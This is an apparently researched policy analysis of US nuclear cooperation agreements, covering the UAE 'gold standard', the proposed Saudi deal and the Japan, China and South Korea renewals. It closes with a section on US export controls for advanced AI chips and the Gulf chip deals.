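Surviving obligations are also hard to enforce after relations break down. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists pre-revolutionary Iran, Israel, Venezuela and Vietnam among the partners whose agreements lapsed. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and highly enriched fuel in the 1960s and never took the reactor back. Inspections in Iran continued because it had joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, which did not depend on its relations with the United States. In South Vietnam, the government was still friendly in 1975, so American technicians were able to fly out the fuel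 of a research reactor at Dalat shortly before North Vietnamese forces took the city.

### Whether the clauses deter

Supporters can point out that no non-nuclear-weapon state has tested a bomb while it had an agreement in force under the 1978 rules. A partner that did so would risk losing its fuel supply, among other things. Cleary argues in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that American power can help convince countries that they benefit from good relations with Washington and would suffer from losing them. Taiwan's decision to give up its weapons program in 1988 fits that argument. However, the record may also reflect the choice of partners, most of which did not want a bomb. The threat of losing cooperation is a weaker deterrent for a country that has other suppliers and doesn't need American protection, as India showed.

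The opposing view is that Presidents avoid the findings that would force them to act. A finding would oblige a President to cut off a partner or publicly defend a waiver, while making no finding has no legal consequence. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, written in the 1980s, American controls over India's program were "hardly used at all".

Later cases give this view some support. In 1996 the Clinton administration decided that it lacked grounds to sanction China after a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets suited to enrichment centrifuges. It made that decision under a different law, but had to make a similar judgment about whether Beijing was responsible. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, and had earlier separated a little plutonium. American nuclear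 trade with South Korea continued. The quantities were far too small for a weapon, so a President could reasonably have judged the violation immaterial, but Section 129 did not require him to explain that judgment.

Congress could fix that by requiring the President to report, within a fixed time after the IAEA finds a serious breach, whether he considers it a violation under Section 129. He could still decide that it is not, or waive the cutoff, but he would have to give his reasons.

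## One standard for all partners or terms set case by case

Cutting off a partner's supplies does little good if the partner already has a plant that can make bomb material. Under the "gold standard", a term that dates from the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the partner promises never to build one. Only two of the 26 agreements in force meet this standard. The Saudi agreement would not, so the dispute over it is also about whether Washington should hold every partner to the same terms.

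### What the UAE accepted

In 2008 the UAE announced that it would buy reactor fuel abroad instead of making its own. Article 7 of the U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) made that policy legally binding. The UAE may not have an enrichment or reprocessing plant, a heavy water plant or a plutonium fuel factory, regardless of who supplied the technology or the uranium. An ordinary partner needs American approval only for work on US-obligated material.

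The other special provision required the UAE to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. The UAE did so in December 2010, a year after the agreement took effect.

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, demand its exports back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It must first consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, should normally allow time to correct it. The ban in Article 7 continues after the agreement's 30-year term for as long as material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country.

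In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable fuel supply and gave the UAE advance approval to send spent fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing. Any plutonium recovered there could go back to the UAE only with American consent. Under Article 12, both countries keep their treaty rights to peaceful nuclear energy, so the UAE did not concede that it lacked the right it agreed not to use.

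The UAE also got a clause on equal treatment. The United States confirmed that its terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East in a nuclear cooperation agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010) reprints the procedure:

1. If a neighbor gets better terms, the UAE may ask for full details. Washington must provide them as far as American law and its agreement with the neighbor allow.
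2. The UAE may then ask for consultations on the "possibility of amending" its own agreement to restore equal terms.

The clause does not change the UAE's terms automatically, and the United States does not have to accept an amendment. Congress would also review any amendment. The model for the clause was a 1981 agreement with Egypt that is no longer in force.

The clause covers only American nuclear cooperation agreements in one region. The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker* reports that after the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, the UAE's ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, told Representative Ed Royce that America's friends would now want to enrich too. The Iran deal was not a 123 agreement, so it gave the UAE no claim under the clause. The UAE embassy said the government had not formally changed its position.

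### From model to exception

President Obama told Congress in 2009 that the agreement with the United Arab Emirates could be a model for the region, and a State Department spokesperson called it "the gold standard" the following year. Jordan, the next country in line, would not give up the option to enrich uranium. In December 2013, after a review by several agencies, the administration announced that it would consider each country individually and not require every partner to renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

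Two agreements from that period show the policy in practice. Taiwan's, signed the same month, included a binding renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing. Vietnam's, signed in May 2014, only states in its preamble that the country intends to buy fuel on the international market. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, some in Congress were unhappy with the Vietnam agreement, but Congress did not try to block it. Washington was stricter in the Middle East, where it still demanded a binding promise from Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and talks with both stalled.

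Members of Congress tried to write the standard into law. In 2011 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill by Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen that would have blocked any agreement without these promises unless Congress voted to approve it. Neither that bill nor the one Marco Rubio and Edward Markey later wrote for Saudi Arabia became law. The most effective measure was a spending restriction. Through fiscal year 2025, Congress limited the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted enhanced safeguards and gave up enrichment and reprocessing (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In November 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, and its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, said that a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard.

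Kerr and Nikitin list 26 agreements in force, one of them with the IAEA, and record which of the other 25 partners have an Additional Protocol. They treat the UAE's ban on enrichment and reprocessing as unique, but Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, correctly notes that Taiwan has one too.

| Commitment | How many | Which partners |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing | 2 of 26 agreements | UAE and Taiwan |
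| Political pledge to buy fuel abroad | 2 of 26 agreements | Mexico and Vietnam |
| Additional Protocol in force | 23 of 25 partners | All except Argentina and Brazil |

The last row shows which partners have a protocol, whether or not the 123 agreement requires one. Some of the protocols, including India's, are weaker than the IAEA's model text.

People often use "gold standard" for both the enrichment commitment and the Additional Protocol, which hides how differently partners have treated them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright appeared to confuse the two when he said that only two American partners had adopted the protocol, though Menton points out that all but two have. Washington has made exceptions on enrichment for years, but it has required the protocol of new partners since George W. Bush's presidency. In a 2020 message to the IAEA quoted by the Arms Control Association, President Trump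 urged all countries to adopt it.

### The argument for uniform terms

Supporters of a single standard worry first about precedent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* warns that the Emiratis, and then the next buyer, might seek the same relaxed terms as Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association also expects trouble with Iran. Trump has suggested that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, but Iran has long refused limits that other countries do not face.

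A second argument for a single standard is fairness. The UAE gave up enrichment at the start, while Saudi Arabia refused for more than a decade and got a path to it. If terms depend on how long a government holds out, the most cooperative partners get the worst terms.

Uniform terms also help American negotiators resist pressure to drop a demand, because they can refuse without insulting the partner if the law forbids the concession. The nine conditions already work this way, since an agreement that leaves one out needs a vote of approval in Congress.

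Advocates of flexibility reply that the proposed rule would not be uniform. Japan reprocesses spent fuel with American consent, and several European countries enrich uranium. A rule for new partners alone would require Jordan to give up something that Japan keeps. A firm rule also might not secure a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, since Jordan refused to make one and still has no agreement.

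### The argument for flexible terms

The Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments believe this includes enrichment under safeguards. These governments see permanently giving up enrichment as a loss of sovereignty, even if they have no plans for an enrichment plant. Supporters of the gold standard can answer that the treaty does not require the United States to sell reactors on any particular terms. Under its agreement, the UAE keeps the right but promises not to use it.

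The commercial argument against strict terms is that they send customers to Russia and China, which Menton says dominate the reactor market. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. In the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, Jennifer Gordon, who leads the think tank's nuclear energy work, argues that the kingdom was going to buy reactors anyway and the only question was from whom. In her view, American involvement gives Washington influence over the program and ensures cooperation on nonproliferation.

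The UAE's experience suggests that strict terms do not decide who gets the contract. The UAE accepted the strictest terms of any partner, and within weeks of the agreement taking effect it chose a South Korean company to build four reactors. American companies won consulting work and supplied some parts. Russia also has a commercial reason not to export enrichment plants, because its state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. The Arms Control Association says American companies could lose fuel sales if Saudi Arabia made fuel for its American reactors.

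The argument about influence is stronger. A partner that refuses the gold standard but signs an ordinary agreement still accepts the nine conditions, including American consent over plutonium made in American reactors. Without an agreement, Washington gets none of these rights. But the influence depends on the partner buying something, and Washington has the most leverage before it signs.

Most countries do not want an enrichment plant, because buying fuel is cheaper, so a binding promise not to enrich makes little difference to them. It matters for the few that might want a plant, and those governments are the most likely to refuse. As a fixed rule, the gold standard therefore mainly determines which countries the United States will not supply. Refusing supply may be right for a country that threatens to build a bomb, but the rule is a poor reason to lose an agreement with a country like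 Vietnam.

The Additional Protocol is a better candidate for a universal rule. Nearly every partner already has one, and requiring it would not stop a country from enriching uranium for peaceful purposes. Congress could treat Argentina and Brazil separately because of their mutual inspections.

### Enrichment under the Saudi agreement

Until 2025, the case-by-case policy was strictest in the Middle East, where American officials worried most about proliferation. The Saudi agreement reverses this. It omits the binding renunciation that Washington had demanded in the region, and it replaces the Additional Protocol, which Washington had required almost everywhere, with a narrower safeguards agreement.

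During the two-year joint study, officials are to consider options for enriching uranium covered by the agreement, including technologies that companies would develop or demonstrate in the United States and might later deploy in Saudi Arabia. They must also consider the IAEA's ability to safeguard a plant. The two governments would then consult on transferring sensitive technology or facilities.

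The 5 percent enrichment limit on an American-supplied plant is enough for ordinary reactors. After a second study, the limit would be almost 20 percent, a level some research and advanced reactors use but the two large reactors Saudi Arabia plans would not need. Iran's limit under the 2015 deal was 3.67 percent.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, by the IAEA's measure, takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium, 1,200 from uranium at 5 percent, and 430 from uranium at 20 percent. A lower enrichment limit therefore makes any stolen stock less useful, but it does much less to restrain a government that controls the plant. A plant large enough to fuel the two planned reactors would perform about 350,000 units a year, so it could in principle do the 1,200 units in little more than a day. In practice the operators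 would need longer because they would have to rearrange the centrifuges, and inspectors might notice.

This makes control of the plant more important than the percentage limit. According to press reports, Americans would build and run a "black box" plant that kept Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. Commercial plants in France and New Mexico already use centrifuges from a European manufacturer that keeps its designs secret. But France and the United States both had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology, so those plants are a weak test of how well secrecy would keep the technology from a host that wanted it.

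The Arms Control Association lists several ways knowledge could leak. Saudi officials might learn details during the joint study, the kingdom's nuclear regulator might need design information to license the plant, and Saudi Arabia would have to declare the plant to the IAEA. Menton also notes that in a war, Iran, whose own enrichment plants the United States and Israel recently bombed, might retaliate against a Saudi one. American staff would then be working at a military target.

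Officials have played down the chance that any of this will happen. Trump posted that there would be "no enrichment of material", and Wright said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term because it did not yet have a reactor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warned in July that officials might use the "no enrichment" message to present the deal as low-risk, and urged Congress to read the fine print. The deal's text describes a "potential future pathway" to enrichment in both countries.

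Menton thinks the study may only postpone the issue, and finds it hard to imagine the study justifying a Saudi plant now. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council argues that it should conclude that the kingdom can rely on imported fuel. A finding against a plant would keep American technology out. But if Saudi Arabia could build its own plant after ten years, as The Wall Street Journal has reported, the finding would not settle whether the country ever enriches uranium.

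### The side letters

If the report of a ten-year wait is accurate, Saudi Arabia would accept a tighter limit during those ten years than an ordinary agreement imposes. Afterward it would be much freer than the UAE. The public text does not mention the wait, which may be in one of the two confidential letters.

The letters may also explain the commercial side of the deal. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy promised a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. Companies can qualify through American licenses, pending applications or Energy Department funding, but the two governments may add any other supplier in writing. Menton wants Congress to ask how long any exclusive rights would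 last and whether they depend on enrichment. If Saudi Arabia could drop American suppliers once Washington refused an enrichment plant, American companies would have a reason to lobby for one.

Secrecy also makes it harder to keep other countries from seeking the same terms. Washington may have won concessions in the letters that would justify the Saudi terms, but other governments cannot see those concessions. They will base their demands on the public text, which shows mostly what Saudi Arabia gained.

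### What the UAE and others could ask for

The UAE has the clearest claim. Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE can ask for details and then for consultations. The United States could withhold the side letters if its arrangements with Saudi Arabia require secrecy, and could argue that a study does not amount to better terms. The UAE could answer that Saudi Arabia has a route to enrichment while its own agreement bans it, and that Washington did not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The UAE also has the better commercial case for an enrichment plant, because it has four operating reactors and Saudi Arabia has none.

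The UAE may still choose not to ask for equal terms. It banned enrichment and reprocessing in its own law in 2009, its officials have said that the commitment also applies to work with other suppliers, and its reputation for restraint has value. But Allison Minor, also of the Atlantic Council, sees the better terms as a way for Riyadh to signal its standing, at a time when relations between Saudi Arabia and the UAE have worsened. The UAE might therefore want equal terms even if it never intended to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

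Jordan could reopen its talks by asking for the Saudi terms. Egypt, whose old agreement promised equal treatment, could seek a similar clause in a new one. Daniel Shapiro, a former American ambassador to Israel, warns that Egypt and Turkey might feel they have to match Saudi capabilities. None of these governments could offer a program as lucrative as the one Saudi Arabia promises, so Washington could refuse them. But it would have to explain why a country whose crown prince has threatened to build a bomb received better terms.

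Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, has proposed combining extensive verification of all possible Saudi nuclear sites with a shared regional fuel cycle, according to the EFI Foundation's *Moniz in The Economist Assessing U.S-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. If the Gulf states all took part on the same terms, the UAE would have less reason to invoke its clause, and Saudi Arabia could have a stake in fuel production without a plant of its own. Choosing the host would be the hard part, since that country would still have the machines on its soil. The Arms Control Association fears that separate deals with different conditions will leave governments with less reason to try a regional approach.

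## Renewing and renegotiating agreements

The UAE can ask to reopen its agreement if a neighbor gets better terms, but most partners must wait until theirs is close to expiring. In 1978 the United States tried to reopen all its agreements at once, and the last partners took more than 35 years to accept new ones.

### The order to renegotiate

The 1978 Act required the President to begin renegotiating every existing agreement immediately, or to get partners to accept the new conditions some other way (*42 USC 2153c*). A new agreement had to keep any protections in the old one. The President also had to press partners to apply the conditions to material and equipment they had already bought.

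Partners held valid agreements, some with many years left, and Congress could not make them sign new ones. Washington pressed them mainly by threatening to stop licensing exports. In its 1981 report *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified*, GAO judged that the Act had done little in the short term to build international controls, and that its goals would often take a long time to negotiate.

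Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Norway all had agreements on the new terms by 1984. Australia and Canada gave up little, because they already attached similar conditions to their own uranium sales. Others took longer. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Japan's new agreement took effect in 1988, Euratom's in 1996, Argentina's in 1997, Switzerland's in 1998, Brazil's in 1999, Taiwan's in 2014 and South Korea's in 2015. Argentina and Brazil had refused comprehensive safeguards until 1991. Taiwan and South Korea could wait because the NRC could keep licensing exports to them. Their old agreements already gave the United States a say over reprocessing, and IAEA inspections covered all their nuclear material.

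Euratom, which had not accepted the American terms on reprocessing and transfers, was the hardest case. France and Britain were reprocessing on a commercial scale, and European governments did not want an American veto over plants that had cost them billions, or over shipments between member states. The Act gave a two-year grace period to partners that agreed to negotiate. After it ended in March 1980, trade depended on the yearly executive orders described earlier.

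Clinton (1995) issued the last extension in *Executive Order 12955*. In his letter to Congress that day, Clinton (1995) argued that a cutoff would "eliminate any chance of progress" in the talks and harm relations with Europe more widely. His argument was reasonable, but a president could have made the same argument in any of the previous 15 years, so the licensing deadline put almost no pressure on Euratom.

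The old agreements were due to expire on December 31, 1995, and this deadline did lead the United States and Euratom to sign a new one on November 7. It took effect only on April 12, 1996, so no agreement was in force for more than three months. The new agreement gave the United States its consent rights in writing and gave Euratom long-term approval to reprocess.

### How agreements end or continue

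The 26 agreements now in force treat the end of their terms in several ways:

- Eleven have an end date and no renewal clause, including those with China, Russia, the UAE and the United Kingdom. To continue, the two governments must negotiate a new agreement and send it to Congress for the full review.
- Nine renew automatically, India's for ten years at a time and the others for five. Neither government has to act, and Congress gets no new review.
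- Japan's and Taiwan's have no end date.
- Argentina and Brazil can extend theirs if both sides agree. The Philippines and Singapore must start discussing an extension at least two years before expiry.

Extending an agreement by mutual consent probably requires Congress to act too. In 2014, when the United States and South Korea needed two more years to finish their talks, Congress passed a law allowing the extension.

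These are the next dates, counting the automatic renewal that Turkey's agreement has already had:

| Partner | Current term ends | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | October 16, 2027 | Ends unless both governments extend or replace it |
| Turkey | June 2, 2028 | Renews for five years |
| Switzerland | June 23, 2028 | Renews for five years |
| Ukraine | May 28, 2029 | Ends unless a new agreement replaces it |
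| Brazil | September 15, 2029 | Ends unless both governments extend or replace it |
| Kazakhstan | November 5, 2029 | Ends unless a new agreement replaces it |
| Canada | January 1, 2030 | Renews for five years |

Euratom's first 30 years ended in April 2026, and its agreement now runs to April 2031.

To avoid a gap between agreements with Argentina, the President would have to send Congress a new one by July 18, 2027, or by late June if three weeks of the August recess did not count toward the review period, as apparently happened in 2026. The United States could also use the renewal to ask Argentina to adopt an Additional Protocol, but it has limited leverage because Argentina has its own enrichment technology and sells research reactors abroad, including one to Saudi Arabia.

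Agreements can lapse. President Biden sent Congress a proposed agreement with South Africa in September 2022, but four years later Kerr and Nikitin did not list South Africa among the partners with an agreement in force.

### Japan's thirty years of consent

Japan was already reprocessing when it negotiated its 1988 agreement. Its Tokai plant opened in 1977, after President Carter dropped his opposition and let it process 99 tons of fuel over two years. Japan also had contracts with French and British plants. In the new agreement, it accepted conditions that its 1968 agreement lacked, including the right of return. In exchange, it no longer had to ask permission for each shipment.

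The approvals are in a side document called the implementing agreement. It lists plants where Japan may reprocess US-obligated fuel and store the plutonium, and it lets Japan add new plants that meet agreed safeguards terms. Either government can suspend these approvals in an extreme case, such as withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty.

Representative Dante Fascell, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had asked GAO whether the law allowed advance approval of reprocessing. GAO's *B-230201* (1988) found problems with two of the nine conditions and concluded that advance approval must also pass the tests for subsequent arrangements. Officials could not avoid the timely-warning test by putting their consent in the agreement. They therefore had to judge in 1988 whether reprocessing would be safe enough for the next 30 years, including at plants Japan had not yet built.

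Japan expected to use its plutonium in breeder reactors, but in 2016 it decided to close its prototype. Construction of a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho began in 1993, and its owner has postponed completion more than two dozen times. At the end of 2024, Japan owned about 44 tons of separated plutonium, or about 5,500 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. Nobody has accused Japan of diverting any of it, but under case-by-case approval American officials could have asked what each new batch was for.

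When the initial term of the U.S.-Japan agreement ended on July 17, 2018, neither government had given notice to end the agreement, so it continued without a new congressional review. Either side can now end it with six months' notice, which makes Japan's position a little less secure and may have given American officials some influence. Two weeks after the initial term ended, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the country's plutonium stockpile, as Washington had been urging. The stockpile has since shrunk by about three tons.

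### China's renewal in 2015

China's first agreement dated from 1985, but trade under it could not start until 1998. The replacement took effect on October 29, 2015, and expires 30 years later with no provision for renewal.

The 1985 agreement left reprocessing to later talks. The new one gives China advance consent to reprocess US-obligated fuel and to enrich US-obligated uranium to less than 20 percent, but only at plants that China makes available for IAEA safeguards. It is also stricter about inspections, because it places American supplies under China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whereas the 1985 agreement provided only for exchanges of information and visits.

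Critics objected that China would gain experience in handling plutonium and could apply it to its weapons program, even if American-origin plutonium stayed out of bombs. They also worried about the coolant pumps in the American reactors China was buying, because similar technology could make submarines quieter. Members of Congress pointed to Chinese companies that had supplied Iran's missile program. The Obama administration and the nuclear industry answered that reactor sales to China were worth billions of dollars, and that without a new agreement China would buy from other countries and Washington would lose its controls.

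The concern about technology proved well founded. In April 2016 American prosecutors charged China General Nuclear, a Chinese state company, with recruiting American engineers to work on its reactors without the Part 810 authorization they needed. In October 2018 the Energy Department adopted a policy of refusing most new technology transfers to China and all transfers to that company. The agreement stayed in force. The United States could tighten licensing at any time, but it needed China's consent to change the agreement.

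### South Korea's route to enrichment

South Korea wanted advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel in its 2015 agreement but could not get it, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (Kim, 2026). Instead it got the joint commission, which can consider proposals for enrichment below 20 percent, though the two governments must agree in writing. South Korea did get advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing and to do some laboratory work on spent fuel.

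In 2011 the two governments had also begun a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing, which separates spent fuel in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. The study ended in 2021 without American consent to a commercial plant. Joint studies can therefore delay a decision for years, and the Saudi study might do the same.

In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, which the North broke, South Korea had also promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. American officials had long opposed such plants in the South on nonproliferation grounds. In a joint fact sheet from November 2025 on a summit between Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung, the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful use, but did not approve a plant.

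That promise was part of a larger deal. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) lists the other parts as $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, lower tariffs and American backing for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. None of these commitments is legally conditional on the others.

Formal talks opened in Seoul on June 2 and 3, 2026. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) describes three possible outcomes: a full revision of the 123 agreement, a partial amendment, or new implementing rules. A revision or amendment would require a 90-day review in Congress. New implementing rules could be quicker if they relied on the joint commission, because a written approval under the existing agreement would go through as a subsequent arrangement, which would give Congress much less time to object.

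Condition 3 of Section 123 bars military use of civil supplies, so South Korea would need a separate military agreement to carry out its plan to buy American fuel for its submarines. Congress would also review that agreement.

The talks have hardly moved since June. The two governments planned another round for July but did not set a date, and IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026) attributed the delay partly to Washington's focus on the Middle East. Lee raised enrichment and reprocessing with Trump at the United Nations in September, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD'den kritik görüşme* (2026). Ji reported that by early November Lee's national security office had acknowledged that slow investment was holding up the security talks. On November 18, *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다* (송, 2026) described the talks on nuclear fuel as still stalled. South Korean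 politicians from both main parties were planning to lobby the Democrats, who will soon control Congress.

The commercial case for enrichment is stronger in South Korea than in Saudi Arabia. South Korea has about 26 gigawatts of reactors, which need more than three million separative work units a year, about nine times what the two planned Saudi reactors would use. South Korea also buys some of its enriched uranium from Russia and would like to stop depending on it. But a plant of that size could also serve a weapons program, and polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. Members of Congress and Washington think tanks have warned that enrichment could lead to a South Korean nuclear weapon.

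South Koreans have also compared their treatment with Saudi Arabia's. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued in July that the Saudi deal exposed an inconsistency in American policy. The comparison is only partly fair, because Saudi Arabia has a study and a possible route to enrichment, and South Korea has had a possible route since 2015. But South Korea has an Additional Protocol and Saudi Arabia does not, so Washington would struggle to explain approving Saudi enrichment first.

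### What gives a partner bargaining power

Most of the partners that got long-term consent to reprocess already had reprocessing plants. Euratom, Japan and India were running them when they negotiated. China had a pilot plant and the world's largest reactor construction program. In 2015 South Korea had more than 20 reactors and was building four in the UAE, but it had no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and it got only a joint commission to discuss the issue. The UAE had no nuclear industry and agreed to forgo both technologies.

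Having fuel plants therefore seems to matter more than having many reactors. Refusing consent to Japan or Euratom would not have closed their plants, which could have handled fuel from other suppliers, and might only have persuaded customers to avoid American uranium. Refusing South Korea prevented a plant from being built. Other explanations are possible, since South Korea had a secret weapons program in the 1970s and Washington was trying to stop enrichment in North Korea. Still, this pattern gives governments a reason to build plants before negotiating.

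South Korea's bargaining power has changed because the United States needs South Korean companies to build reactors. An American official said in October that their participation in nuclear expansion was "almost mandatory" (Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). South Korea's ambassador, Kang Kyung-wha, has said that the two governments agreed on a framework for South Korean companies to invest up to $120 billion in eight large American reactors (정 (2026), in *강경화 "핵잠·원자력 협력 진전되면 한미동맹 강화*). But the terms were in dispute for much of the year. In September, Lee (2026), in *Korea-US $200 bil. investment talks hit last-stage hurdles over 'commercial viability'*, listed reactors among the points holding up the wider investment talks.

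So far the investment has given Washington at least as much influence as it has given Seoul. The United States has not yet delivered on enrichment, and South Korea's delays give Washington a reason to wait. The same American official said the United States had put about $3 billion into its own enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. That gives Washington another reason to sell South Korea enriched uranium rather than help it make its own.

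### Whether terms have tightened

The written terms have become stricter since 1978. Every agreement now in force meets the nine conditions except India's, which has a special waiver. Many older agreements had no right of return, and Euratom's gave the United States no say over reprocessing. Congress has also regained some control over renewals, because none of the six agreements that have taken effect since South Korea's in November 2015 renews automatically and Congress will review any successor.

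The United States has used its consent rights more loosely. It approved years of reprocessing in advance for Japan, Euratom, India and China, and it now supports a process toward enrichment in South Korea after opposing enrichment there for decades. For a partner with its own fuel plants, the right to approve reprocessing has mostly become a right to object in an emergency. That right still matters because the old agreements gave Washington no such right over Euratom's reprocessing.

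## How large AI chip exports are authorized now

No American law requires a foreign government to sign an agreement before its companies can buy AI chips. The Commerce Department can license a sale without one, and buyers in most countries do not need a license. The United States has made chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but they depend on the administration's discretion, and many of their terms are secret.

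### Which chips and buyers need a license

Large AI chip exports are controlled under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President control exports of dual-use goods. BIS runs the controls. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, so the President's authority over these exports is delegated by Congress (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The Act has no equivalent of Section 123's nine conditions. It also lets BIS put rules into effect without first proposing them and taking comments, as agencies usually must, so chip policy can change very quickly.

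BIS decides which chips to control mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold since October 2023 has been 4,800. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 are also controlled if they pack enough performance into each square millimeter, which stops a company from avoiding the limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. Servers that contain controlled chips need the same licenses.

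Whether a controlled chip needs a license depends on three things:

- **Where it is going.** BIS requires licenses for groups of countries that include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. On November 19, 2026, it added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.
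- **Who owns the buyer.** A company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, needs a license wherever it takes delivery. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Wise, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.
- **Who will use it remotely.** Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the same day in November, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in those same countries.

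The remote-use control covers access that BIS had previously regulated mostly through the terms of individual licenses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across linked ones. That is about 760 H200s, or 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, which would fill fewer than three racks. A Chinese company renting 750 H200s would stay under the limit and could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in roughly five months. That run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips.

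Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The control also applies if a site takes on such customers after its chips arrive. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in official documents. Within a week, Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

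### From country caps to single deals

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide system for authorizing AI chip exports. It would have left 18 close allies and partners almost unrestricted and kept embargoed countries shut out. Every other country would have been capped at about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, through 2027. Approved data center operators could have received more, and a government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could have doubled its cap. The rule came closer than any other American rule to linking chip volumes to agreements between governments.

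Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove it until November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear during those 18 months which parts of the rule still applied. The formal repeal also removed a planned control on exporting the weights of the most advanced AI models.

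The administration replaced the caps with separate deals, starting in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies there. If G42's 100,000 chips were GB300s, they would equal about 380,000 H100s a year. The abandoned cap would have allowed the whole country 50,000 over three years. A five-gigawatt campus could hold roughly two million GB300s, or about four years of deliveries at the reported rate.

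Licenses came more slowly. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* attributes the delay partly to China's role in the region and to resistance within the U.S. government. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had new licenses for the UAE covering the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 it already had there. Later that month the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, about a third of its reported yearly share.

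### The UAE's special status

In July 2026 BIS went much further by introducing company-by-company approval, which it justified partly by the UAE's commitments to protect American technology (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licenses for AI chips, and neither do eight American companies in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

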